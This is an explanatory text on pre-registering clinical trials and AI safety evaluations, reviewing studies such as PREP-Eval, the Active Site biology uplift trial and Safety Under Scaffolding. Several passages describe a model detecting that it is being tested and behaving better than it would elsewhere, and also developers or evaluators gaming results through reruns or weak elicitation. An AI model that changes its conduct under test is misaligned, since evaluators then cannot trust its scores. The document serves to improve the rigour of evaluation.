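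In 2015, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues published *Restoring Study 329*, a re-analysis based on the manufacturer's internal report and individual patient records. The 2001 article on the trial had listed five serious events on paroxetine under "emotional lability", a term that can suggest little more than mood swings but here included suicidal thoughts and gestures. Le Noury's team recoded the events from the doctors' original descriptions, using the MedDRA dictionary. They counted 11 patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour among the 93 on paroxetine, far more than on placebo. They also found that paroxetine treated depression no better than placebo.

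Two of the re-analysts had worked as experts for lawyers suing antidepressant makers, which is a reason for some caution about how they judged borderline cases. A 2004 FDA analysis of antidepressant trials in children and adolescents also supports the main finding. It found suicidal thinking or behaviour in about 4% of patients on the drugs and 2% on placebo.

This kind of audit takes too much work to be routine. The re-analysts spent about 1,000 hours on the detailed case records of only a third of the patients. It would have been much easier for the investigators to define suicidal behaviour as a safety endpoint, and list the terms to count, before the trial began.

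### Whether registration helps

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). They examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary endpoint. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. Investigators had registered all the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

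Such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but registration is only one possible cause. Standard treatment for heart disease had improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add any benefit. Trial methods had also improved, and the most promising drugs may increasingly have gone to company-funded trials. Registration and publication date changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations. The later trials were no less likely to use a placebo, and industry co-funding was unrelated to success.

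About half of the later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary endpoint. If the investigators had been free to choose the primary endpoint afterwards, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000. Registration is therefore a plausible part of the explanation for the drop. But this evidence is about claims of benefit, and does not show whether registration makes investigators more likely to report harms.

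Registration also works only if it happens in time. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* found that investigators had failed to register about a quarter of trials without industry sponsors before enrolling participants, compared with 7.8% of industry-sponsored trials. Industry funding was also associated with roughly 80% lower odds of a changed endpoint in two of the audits, those of cancer-drug trials and sleep trials. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado suggest that companies may plan trials more thoroughly, but also that they may leave unfavourable trials unpublished, which an audit of published articles would miss.

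In the same cancer-drug audit, investigators had switched the primary endpoint in 24% of the trials they registered late and 14% of those they registered on time, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). An investigator who registers after seeing the results can enter the endpoint that came out best, and the article will then match the registry.

A vague registry entry can protect investigators in the same way. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found that only 71 of 162 registered primary endpoints (44%) included both the method and the time of measurement, compared with 58 of 69 (84%) in journal articles. Investigators therefore often did not make these details public until they published their results. Auditors usually exclude vague entries because they have nothing definite to compare, so published rates of switching omit some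 of the trials in which investigators had the most freedom to switch endpoints.

Journals could check the registry before accepting an article, but giving reviewers the information may not be enough. In a trial described in the 2023 review, sending peer reviewers details of each study's registration did not reduce discrepancies. Another group has tested whether it is feasible to assign one reviewer specifically to look for them.

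## Writing and registering a plan for an AI safety evaluation

A trial registration does little good if it is late or vague, and both problems are worse in tests of AI models. An evaluator can run a test in an afternoon and write the plan after seeing the results. A model also has many more settings than a drug, so a vague plan leaves more of them unspecified.

### The parts of an AI endpoint

An endpoint for an AI system has to specify the same things as one for a drug, but some of them have their own names. A scaffold is software around the model that splits up tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls. The grader is the person, program or model that scores the outputs. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to draw out what a model can do.

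| In a trial | In an AI evaluation | What the plan should fix |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and dose | Model version and scaffold | The exact version, the company serving it, the scaffold's code, and whether safeguards are on |
| Patients | Test items | How many there are, where they come from and who has seen them |
| Instructions for taking the drug | Prompts and settings | The full text, the randomness of the output (temperature) and the amount of reasoning allowed |
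| Length of follow-up | Number of attempts | Attempts per item, with limits on time and length |
| Adjudicators | Grader | The scoring rules, the grader's version and how people will check its scores |
| Withdrawals and missing data | Exclusions | How to count refusals, crashes and unreadable answers |
| Risk ratio or difference | Summary measure | The formula, with a confidence interval |
| Non-inferiority margin | Threshold | The score that is too high |
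| Regulator's action | Decision | What the developer will do at each result |

A model's name alone does not identify what the evaluator tested. According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example by limiting how much text it can take in. The paper is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

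The number of attempts can matter more than anything else in the table. Suppose a model gets ten attempts at each task in a hacking test and succeeds on 5% of them. Its average score is 5%, but its pass@10 score, which counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds, is about 40%. If most of the ten attempts must succeed, its score is practically zero. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked needs only one success, so pass@10 is the right measure of that danger. If the plan specifies only a "success rate", the evaluator can choose among the three scores after seeing the results.

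Choosing which results to exclude gives evaluators similar freedom. If a model solves 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 40, it scores 30% when refusals count as failures and 50% when the evaluator leaves them out. The lower figure describes the model with its safeguards working, while the higher one is a better guide to what it could do if someone bypassed them.

Published results rarely include enough detail to settle such questions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

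### What takes the place of unblinding

In an AI test, the evaluator can see the scores as soon as the run ends, change a prompt, and start another run minutes later. A sponsor disappointed by the results of a double-blind trial cannot easily do the same, because unblinding happens once, after months or years of work.

The nearest equivalent to unblinding is the first time anyone runs the model on the final test items. Until then, evaluators can change the prompts or the grader without knowing how the change will affect the result. The plan should therefore prohibit running the model on the final items until everything else is fixed, and specify which run counts.

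Selective reruns are the main risk, because they take little effort and leave no public trace. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and it passes the evaluation if it complies with no more than 2 out of 200. It should fail, since it will comply with 4 on average, but it will pass by chance about 24% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times and reports the best result, the model will pass 74% of the time. With ten runs, it will pass 93% of the time. These figures assume that the failures vary at random from run to run. If the model complies with the same four requests every time, rerunning the test won't change the result, though rewording the prompts might.

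In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. They expect safety tests could have the same problem in future.

Some reruns are legitimate, such as when a server fails or the grader misreads an answer's format. But people look harder for faults after an unwelcome score and may not look at all after a reassuring one. To avoid this bias, the plan can list the faults that void a run and require a check for them before anyone sees the score. The network recommends keeping full logs and labelling each run as debugging, development or final. Evaluators should also publish the number of runs of each kind.

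### PREP-Eval, phase by phase

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a complete procedure for planning, registering and reporting an AI evaluation. It was partly a response to recent reports in which the largest developers said little about why they had chosen particular tests or whether they had run others and left them out.

The procedure has six phases. As an example, suppose a pharmacy chain wants to know how often a chatbot recommends unsafe doses.

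1. **Goals and objectives.** The team writes down why it is testing and who will use the result (step 1.1), what exactly it is testing and how precise the answer must be (1.2), and what money, staff and access it has (1.3). The pharmacy might want the rate of unsafe advice to within one percentage point.
2. **Evaluation design.** The team reviews existing methods, chooses one and specifies the analysis. It has to justify the choice, and a benchmark's popularity is not a sufficient reason. If about 2% of the chatbot's answers are unsafe, the pharmacy needs roughly 750 questions to get the precision it wants.
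3. **Project plan.** The team circulates a draft plan and revises it (3.1). It then deposits the goals, design and plan in a time-stamped repository (3.2), leaving out sensitive details such as staff names. The registration can be public or private.
4. **Data collection.** The team prepares the questions, tries out a few in a pilot, runs the full test and cleans the data.
5. **Data analysis.** The team explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks how robust the results are.
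6. **Conclusions and review.** The team draws its conclusions, reviews what went wrong and decides what to do next. At step 6.4 it completes the registration with a final report that documents and explains every deviation from the plan.

The last step makes the registration useful to readers, who would otherwise have to spend hours comparing documents to find the changes, as the COMPare researchers did for clinical trials.

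Parts of PREP-Eval are too lenient for a safety endpoint. In phase 5, the team may revise the analysis plan and set exclusion rules after exploring the data, as long as it documents why. In a drug trial, an analysis chosen that late would count only as exploratory, and evaluators should call it exploratory in a safety test too. Changes made after the phase 4 pilot are much less worrying if the pilot uses different questions from the final test.

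Carro and colleagues also deliberately leave out how to decide whether to deploy a model, because the acceptable error rate depends on how the model is used. A 1% error rate may be tolerable in an image classifier and catastrophic in a self-driving car. This is a good reason not to set one threshold for all models, but each plan still needs to state its own threshold and the decision that depends on it.

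The paper applies the procedure to six cases. Five reconstruct existing studies and one is hypothetical, so they show how to fill in the plan but not whether registration makes evaluators report more honestly.

### What other guidance covers before a run

Evaluators can also draw on documents that cover parts of this work. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to develop STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Evaluation Cards are structured public records of AI test results. The network's guidance, published in July 2026, is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests.

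The fourth is NIST AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, and comments were open until 31 March. The network was still citing the draft in July, and there is no sign of a final version. The office responsible for it, CAISI, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

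| Guidance | What it covers before a run | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | No required steps. The final report should give the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, the conditions that would falsify its conclusions, and whether the developer registered them. | The quality of the test itself |
| Evaluation Cards | The underlying framework lists registration, scoring rules, held-out items, pilots and checks for leaked test items. | Most commitments made before a run, which the published cards leave to separate registries |
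| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Setting objectives, choosing benchmarks and designing the test | Everything except automated benchmarks |
| The network's guidance | Purpose, a precise definition of what the test measures, choice of benchmark, test procedure and separate sets of items | Interpretation of results, and several kinds of test that matter for safety |

The network's guidance mainly covers tests of what a model knows or can do when asked, so it has a serious gap for safety work. It excludes attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps a novice do something dangerous. It also leaves most questions about AI agents to other documents.

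The network's guidance mentions pre-registration only in its glossary, which calls it best practice. The definition requires evaluators to document the experiments, draft the report of results, and get both reviewed and approved before they start setting up the model for testing. Drafting the report with blanks for the numbers can reveal that evaluators haven't decided how to interpret a particular score, such as 40%.

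STREAM covers the threshold and the decision better than the others, but only after the evaluation has been run. A developer that registered nothing can comply by saying so.

### Ways to lock the plan

A public registry such as the Open Science Framework dates the plan and keeps the record outside the evaluator's control. Publishing a plan also lets other people criticise it in time to improve it. Carro and colleagues argue that inviting criticism discourages evaluators from registering a study they have already run, because reviewers may ask for changes.

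Publishing a full plan can spoil the test. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations, withholds its patient prompts and grading examples because developers could use them to tune their models to the test. A plan for a test about biological weapons may also contain dangerous information.

If publishing the full plan would reveal hazardous details, a developer can deposit it privately with a third party. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving such details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the public report. This works as registration only if the body receives the plan before the run and is free to reveal that the plan exists. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes the result can keep the whole test secret.

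A third party can hold the test items too. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers never see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Its first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Another option is to publish a cryptographic hash of the plan before the test and the plan itself afterwards. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different hash, and the hash does not reveal what the file contains. Anyone can recompute the hash from the published plan to confirm that the plan has not changed.

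In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) used hashes in a test of how models reason about imaginary laws of physics. Before producing any results, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts in one file, recorded its hash and tagged that version in git, a system that tracks changes to files. An automatic check blocked any edited file that did not match the hash. To correct a mistake, Zhang would have to create a new version and flag the deviation in the results. Under the plan, two AI models scored every answer, and if they disagreed on more than 25% of answers, a person decided the disputed cases.

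A hash can show that a file is unchanged, but not when someone wrote it. The owner of a git repository can rewrite its history, so an outside body needs to record the hash and the date. Even then, a developer could publish hashes of ten plans and later reveal the one that suited the results. A registry that listed every hash from each developer would expose this.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

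None of these methods stops an evaluator from running several versions of a test on an available model, choosing the best one and then registering it as a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a solution for researchers who use AI models to label data. The researcher chooses a method using current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released after registration.

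The researchers tried this on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 scientific reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers took the correct figure to be 0% because the reviews predated public chatbots. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half of all pairs. The researchers counted a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

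The study ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. When a combination produced a false finding on one model, the study checked whether it also produced a false finding on the next model.

| Task | False findings on one model | Disappeared on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 54–88% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 58–84% |

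The researchers registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20. When the researchers simulated a cheat who deliberately registered the most promising combination, at least 60% of the false findings still disappeared. Real effects were about as likely to appear on the next model as in a repeat test of the same model.

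In the full results for the diary task, knowing which combinations had produced false findings on the previous model would have helped a cheat very little. About 24% of all usable results were false findings, compared with 27% for combinations that had produced one before. In the review task, the figures were 12% and 26%, so some of the advantage carried over. Many of the remaining false findings in the diary task probably reflect the lenient 53% cut-off, since the usual significance test would have required 59%.

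An AI developer could use the same method by registering a safety test for its next model. Because the developer has access to that model long before release, it would have to register the plan before a testable version exists. Unlike a researcher using another company's model, the developer could also train the model to pass the test, so an outside evaluator needs to hold the final test items.

Waiting for the next model need not delay an evaluation much. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for a qualifying release from any of the four companies. The wait for a particular developer's next model would usually be longer.

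### Objections to registering evaluations

Evaluators can register a plan before they have written the final prompts. Many object that finding out what a model can do takes trial and error, but they can do this work on separate items. The network suggests using 2 to 5 items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final run. Evaluators do not look at the final items during tuning. They register the tuning process in the plan and freeze the prompts when tuning ends.

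These proportions suit a test of average ability better than a search for rare failures. If an evaluator has 500 items and saves 125 for the final run, a perfect score is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.4%, by the 3/*n* rule. With all 500, the limit would be about 0.6%. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and adds that large collections do not need such a big tuning set. A safety evaluator will usually want to keep most of the items for the final run.

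The plan should also require a minimum amount of tuning. Unlike in tests of useful skills, a low score in a test of dangerous ability suits the developer, who can get one by stopping work on the prompts early.

A test also becomes less useful once the best models all score near the top, because it no longer distinguishes between them. Evaluators call such a test saturated. A developer then has good reason to replace it, but should do so before testing the next model. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80%, and a new model scores 85%. If the developer then decides the test was too easy and switches to a harder one, it has changed the endpoint after seeing the result. The developer can avoid this by naming the replacement test and its threshold in the plan, before any results are seen.

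Developers release models quickly, and Carro and colleagues concede that PREP-Eval is poorly suited to very short deadlines. But a developer can register a standing plan once and reuse it for each model, changing only the model version and the test items. Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. Interpreting the results still takes time, and STREAM requires developers to disclose how long they allowed for this before release.

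Registration cannot help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would elsewhere. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced the pollution. Following a registered plan exactly would have given the same false result. Some AI models write that they suspect a test, and the network advises evaluators to report such remarks alongside the results. A plan can specify how many such remarks would make a good score inconclusive, but a model may also detect a test without writing anything about it.

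### A sample plan

The plan below is for an imaginary developer that wants to know how often its next chatbot will help with dangerous requests. The developer has decided to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more. A 1% rate would be far too high for something like help with a biological weapon.

With 1,000 independent requests, 4 failures give a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 0.91%, and 5 failures give about 1.05%, so the model passes with 4 or fewer failures. A model has about a 3% chance of passing if its true failure rate is 1%, a 44% chance if it is 0.5%, and a 95% chance if it is 0.2%.

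| Part of the plan | Registered commitment |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the model give useful help with a dangerous request if the user can try five times? |
| Model | The first version that the company nominates for release, identified by a file hash, with its public safeguards on and no scaffold. |
| Registration | The company registers the plan before a testable version of the model exists. An outside evaluator holds the full text. A public registry shows its hash, the date and the pass mark. |
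| Final items | 1,000 requests, 100 in each of ten categories of harm. No two are versions of the same request. The outside evaluator writes and holds them. |
| Tuning | Two specialists spend 20 working days each developing an attack prompt on 250 other requests, then freeze it. The prompt must succeed on at least 80% of those requests against an older model known to be unsafe. |
| Settings | Default temperature, maximum reasoning and five attempts per request. |
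| Grader | A fixed version of a grading model selects the most harmful of the five answers. Two experts who do not know which model wrote it apply a written scoring guide. A third expert settles disagreements. |
| Exclusions | None. A refusal counts as safe. A request with no readable answer after one identical rerun counts as a failure. |
| Void runs | A run is void only if it used the wrong model or safeguards, or if a technical fault affected more than 50 requests. The outside evaluator checks this before anyone scores the answers. One repeat is allowed. |
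| Summary measure | Failures divided by 1,000, with the one-sided 95% upper limit and the number of failures in each category. |
| Test recognition | If the model remarks on a possible test in more than 50 requests, a pass becomes inconclusive, and the company delays release until the evaluator has run a more realistic test. |
| Decision | With 0 to 4 failures, this test does not block release. With 5 or more, the company does not release the model until a changed version passes on 1,000 new requests. |
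| Reporting | The company publishes the result of every final run, including void ones, and explains each deviation from the plan. |

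## What pre-registered AI safety studies found

Almost no AI safety evaluations are pre-registered, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). That study is an exception, as is a laboratory trial in which Active Site, a Massachusetts research organisation, tested whether AI models help novices learn biology skills that could be misused.

Researchers often call such help "uplift", meaning an increase in what people can do because they have access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not show.

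### OpenAI's 2024 study and the dispute over corrections

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early study of this kind, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks about creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, then the company's leading model. Graders scored the accuracy of the answers out of ten. With GPT-4, the average score was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 higher among the students.

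OpenAI corrected for its many comparisons, found no statistically significant difference, and described the help as mild at most. It also disclosed that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if accuracy had been the only outcome tested. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, argued that OpenAI should not have applied the correction, because it made a worrying result look like chance.

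Marcus had a good point, because correcting for many tests makes a real harm easier to miss. But a critic who picks the most alarming of many results is also choosing an endpoint after seeing the data. If OpenAI had publicly named total accuracy as its primary endpoint beforehand, it would not have needed a correction, and there would have been little to argue about.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which Active Site had novices do laboratory work, whereas OpenAI's participants only wrote answers. Active Site randomised 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous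 requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. The tasks represented the steps of making a virus but used harmless materials.

The investigators registered the protocol before participants started work. They registered the statistical analysis plan later, but before unblinding. Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their samples and analysed the data did not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, paid for part of the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

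To meet the primary endpoint, a participant had to complete three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five people with the internet alone (6.6%). The test was one-sided, so it could detect only an increase in the success rate with AI. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

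### Why so few participants succeeded

The primary endpoint was what the FDA calls a multi-component endpoint, and few participants met all three conditions. The table shows the result for each task, with counts calculated from the published ratios and differences. The RNA quantification task was not part of the primary endpoint.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
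|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |
| **All of the first three (primary)** | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |

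Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so meeting the endpoint in effect required success at both of the harder tasks. At most nine people in the internet group could have met it, because only nine produced the virus.

Based on pilot simulations, the investigators assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete all three tasks. In a trial of this size, that would have been about 45 people, but only nine succeeded. Cloning was the biggest surprise, since the investigators had expected most participants in both groups to manage it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, also overestimated success, predicting 12% and 27%.

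The choice of endpoint was still reasonable, because someone who can only grow cells is not much of a threat. But the most relevant outcome was also the rarest, as death is in many drug trials.

### Changes and unplanned analyses

The investigators made two notable changes before unblinding. In one of them, made after the laboratory work had ended, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target because they had given participants too little material to reach it. The lower target applied to both groups and could only add successes. The main results table uses only the new target, so readers cannot see how much the change affected the results.

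They also replaced the registered significance test, a z-test, with Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when there are few successes. The primary endpoint would not have come close to significance with either test. But cell culture had 95 successes, plenty for a z-test, which would have given a P value of about 0.04 instead of 0.059. If the registered test also covered the individual tasks, the change turned a significant sign of uplift into a nonsignificant one. The investigators chose the new test without knowing the results by group, so the change is no reason to suspect them, but it does show that the 5% cut-off should count for little here.

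Hong and colleagues chose not to correct for testing four individual tasks, reasoning that each measures a different skill. Even without the correction, no task reached significance in the main analysis. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture (P = 0.025). A Bonferroni correction for four tests would require a P value below 0.0125. The uncorrected result is enough to warrant a follow-up on a possible harm, but it does not quite support the unqualified statement in the paper's discussion that AI access improved cell culture performance.

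Because successes were so rare, the investigators added an analysis that combined all five tasks, including a basic pipetting test. They used a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different effect sizes are, given the data and some starting assumptions. For a "typical" task of this kind, the model estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. The abstract and the section heading both label this analysis "post-hoc", so readers can tell that the trial was not designed around it.

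Another analysis, which split the tasks into 22 steps, is less clearly labelled. At 21 of the steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group got that far. The discussion section calls analyses of this kind exploratory, but the abstract reports the step-by-step finding without a label. The registered plan did include one intermediate milestone per task, and the main analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any of them. A future trial could register progress through the steps as its primary endpoint, which would provide far more data than counting the people who finish everything.

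### How much uplift the result leaves open

The trial was designed to detect a benefit from AI and had no margin for ruling one out, so its nonsignificant result is weak evidence of safety. The 95% interval for the primary endpoint includes the possibility that AI multiplied the success rate by as much as 2.62. The post-hoc model happens to have the same upper limit. For comparison, the drug tofacitinib failed its safety test with an upper limit of 1.94.

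Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the formula used for diabetes drugs, a trial would need about 88 successes to rule out a doubling, or roughly 1,300 people at a success rate of 6.6%.

Most novices failed the full sequence with or without AI. The trial suggests that a very large increase in success from AI is unlikely, but it does not show that AI made no difference. It tested models from mid-2025 on people with four hours of training in how to use them. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case, and developers have since released much stronger models.

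A study with a different endpoint had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems, using models from the same period. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four tests with an expert comparison.

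The two results are compatible because answering questions about biology is easier than doing biology. A developer who saw both results before choosing an endpoint could report either a fourfold gain or no significant difference.

### The main results of *Safety Under Scaffolding*

Gringras studied whether scaffolds make AI models less safe, using 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. XSTest, combined with OR-Bench, tests whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth benchmark tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

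Six models answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer.
- In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers.

The main analysis covers 60,112 scored responses. It excludes all sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro, because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them.

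Gringras registered an equivalence test against direct use, with a margin of plus or minus 2 percentage points and a 90% interval.

| Method | Safe responses | Difference from direct use (95% interval) | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points (−1.2 to −0.2) | Yes |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points (−1.5 to −0.2) | Yes |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points (−8.1 to −6.4) | No |

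Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions. The other two scaffolds were significantly worse than direct use but stayed within the margin.

Changes on single benchmarks were much larger than these averages. The next table shows the difference from direct use in percentage points, with the four equivalent results in bold.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
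|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | **−0.2** | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | **+0.6** | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | −5.2 | **−0.5** | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | **+0.3** | +2.1 | +0.2 |

The multi-agent scaffold passed overall because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset a loss of 7.6 points on BBQ. The BBQ loss came from questions where the passage contained the answer, on which accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Accuracy rose slightly on the other questions. BBQ counts any wrong answer as a failure, including an overcautious "cannot be determined", so a lower score does not always mean more prejudice.

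The models differed as well. Map-reduce lowered the overall score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 15.5 points but raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 0.8.

### How question format and grading change the score

Map-reduce often removed the answer options from a multiple-choice question before passing its parts on. Gringras suspected that this explained some of the damage and added the options back for 200 questions and five models. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Part of the apparent loss of safety therefore probably came from the benchmarks' question format.

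A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions, using five models. Open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 points higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 9.2 points lower. All these differences are larger than the 2-point margin, so if a plan doesn't specify the format, the choice of format could determine the verdict.

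The experiment cannot show how much of the gap comes from the format itself, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers by matching letters, while an AI model graded the open-ended ones. Gringras also added the experiment after seeing the map-reduce results, but fixed its design before collecting data.

The choice of grader had an even larger effect on some findings. Under the registered plan, an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether responses to XSTest and OR-Bench were refusals. An earlier version of the study searched the responses for typical refusal phrases. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

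Gringras went back to the registered grader and compared five exploratory findings under each method. The phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. In one, the phrase search showed a 14.2-point drop for the model DeepSeek, while the AI judge showed a 3.6-point rise. In another, the phrase search flagged harmful information in 39.3% of the answers to parts of a question, compared with 4.4% for the AI judge.

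Registration helped here by giving Gringras a reason, independent of the results, to prefer one grader, but it did not make that grader accurate. In a large check, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the grader on about 95% of responses, but in a sample of 50, GPT-5.2's agreement with it was only moderate (kappa 0.49).

### Specification curves

An analyst with a registered grader still has to decide which models to include and how to treat unreadable answers. In Gringras's study, ReAct lowered Gemini's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were left out.

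A specification curve shows how much such decisions matter. The analyst lists several defensible options for each decision, runs every combination, and plots the results in order of size. The main curve in *Safety Under Scaffolding* combines three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers, which makes 18 analyses for each scaffold.

Map-reduce was significantly worse than direct use in all 18 analyses. The odds ratio for a safe response ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, where 1 means no difference. The multi-agent result was significant in 15 of the 18 and the ReAct result in 12, so those conclusions depend more on the analyst's choices. In a wider set of analyses, map-reduce was significantly worse in 233 (91%) of the 256 that included it.

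Choosing different analyses after the fact could not easily have made the map-reduce result disappear. But the 18 analyses reuse the same responses, so they are not 18 separate pieces of evidence. A curve also covers only the choices its author thought of. The registered plan was to run between 1,000 and 2,000 analyses covering many more decisions, and neither curve includes nearly that many. For a suspected harm, a curve is best used to test how robust a registered result is. If it replaced the registered analysis, a sponsor could call the product safe because most of the results were nonsignificant.

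### An uncertain overall score

Developers and buyers would like a single safety score for each model. Gringras estimated how reliable such a score would be, using a generalizability coefficient (G). G is close to 1 if models keep roughly the same relative positions whichever benchmarks and scaffolds the evaluator chooses, and close to 0 if their positions depend mostly on that choice.

The estimate of G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Five models and four benchmarks are too few to tell whether the overall score is nearly worthless or very good. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, with almost as wide an interval. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported a G of 0.000 and called composite safety scores "statistically incoherent". That claim was too strong, and a revision from October concedes that the data cannot show that the reliability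 is zero. The multi-agent scaffold provides a stronger reason to report each benchmark separately, because its average was acceptable despite a large loss on bias.

### Which deviations matter

Gringras publishes a table of departures from the registered plan, which makes it possible to judge them one at a time.

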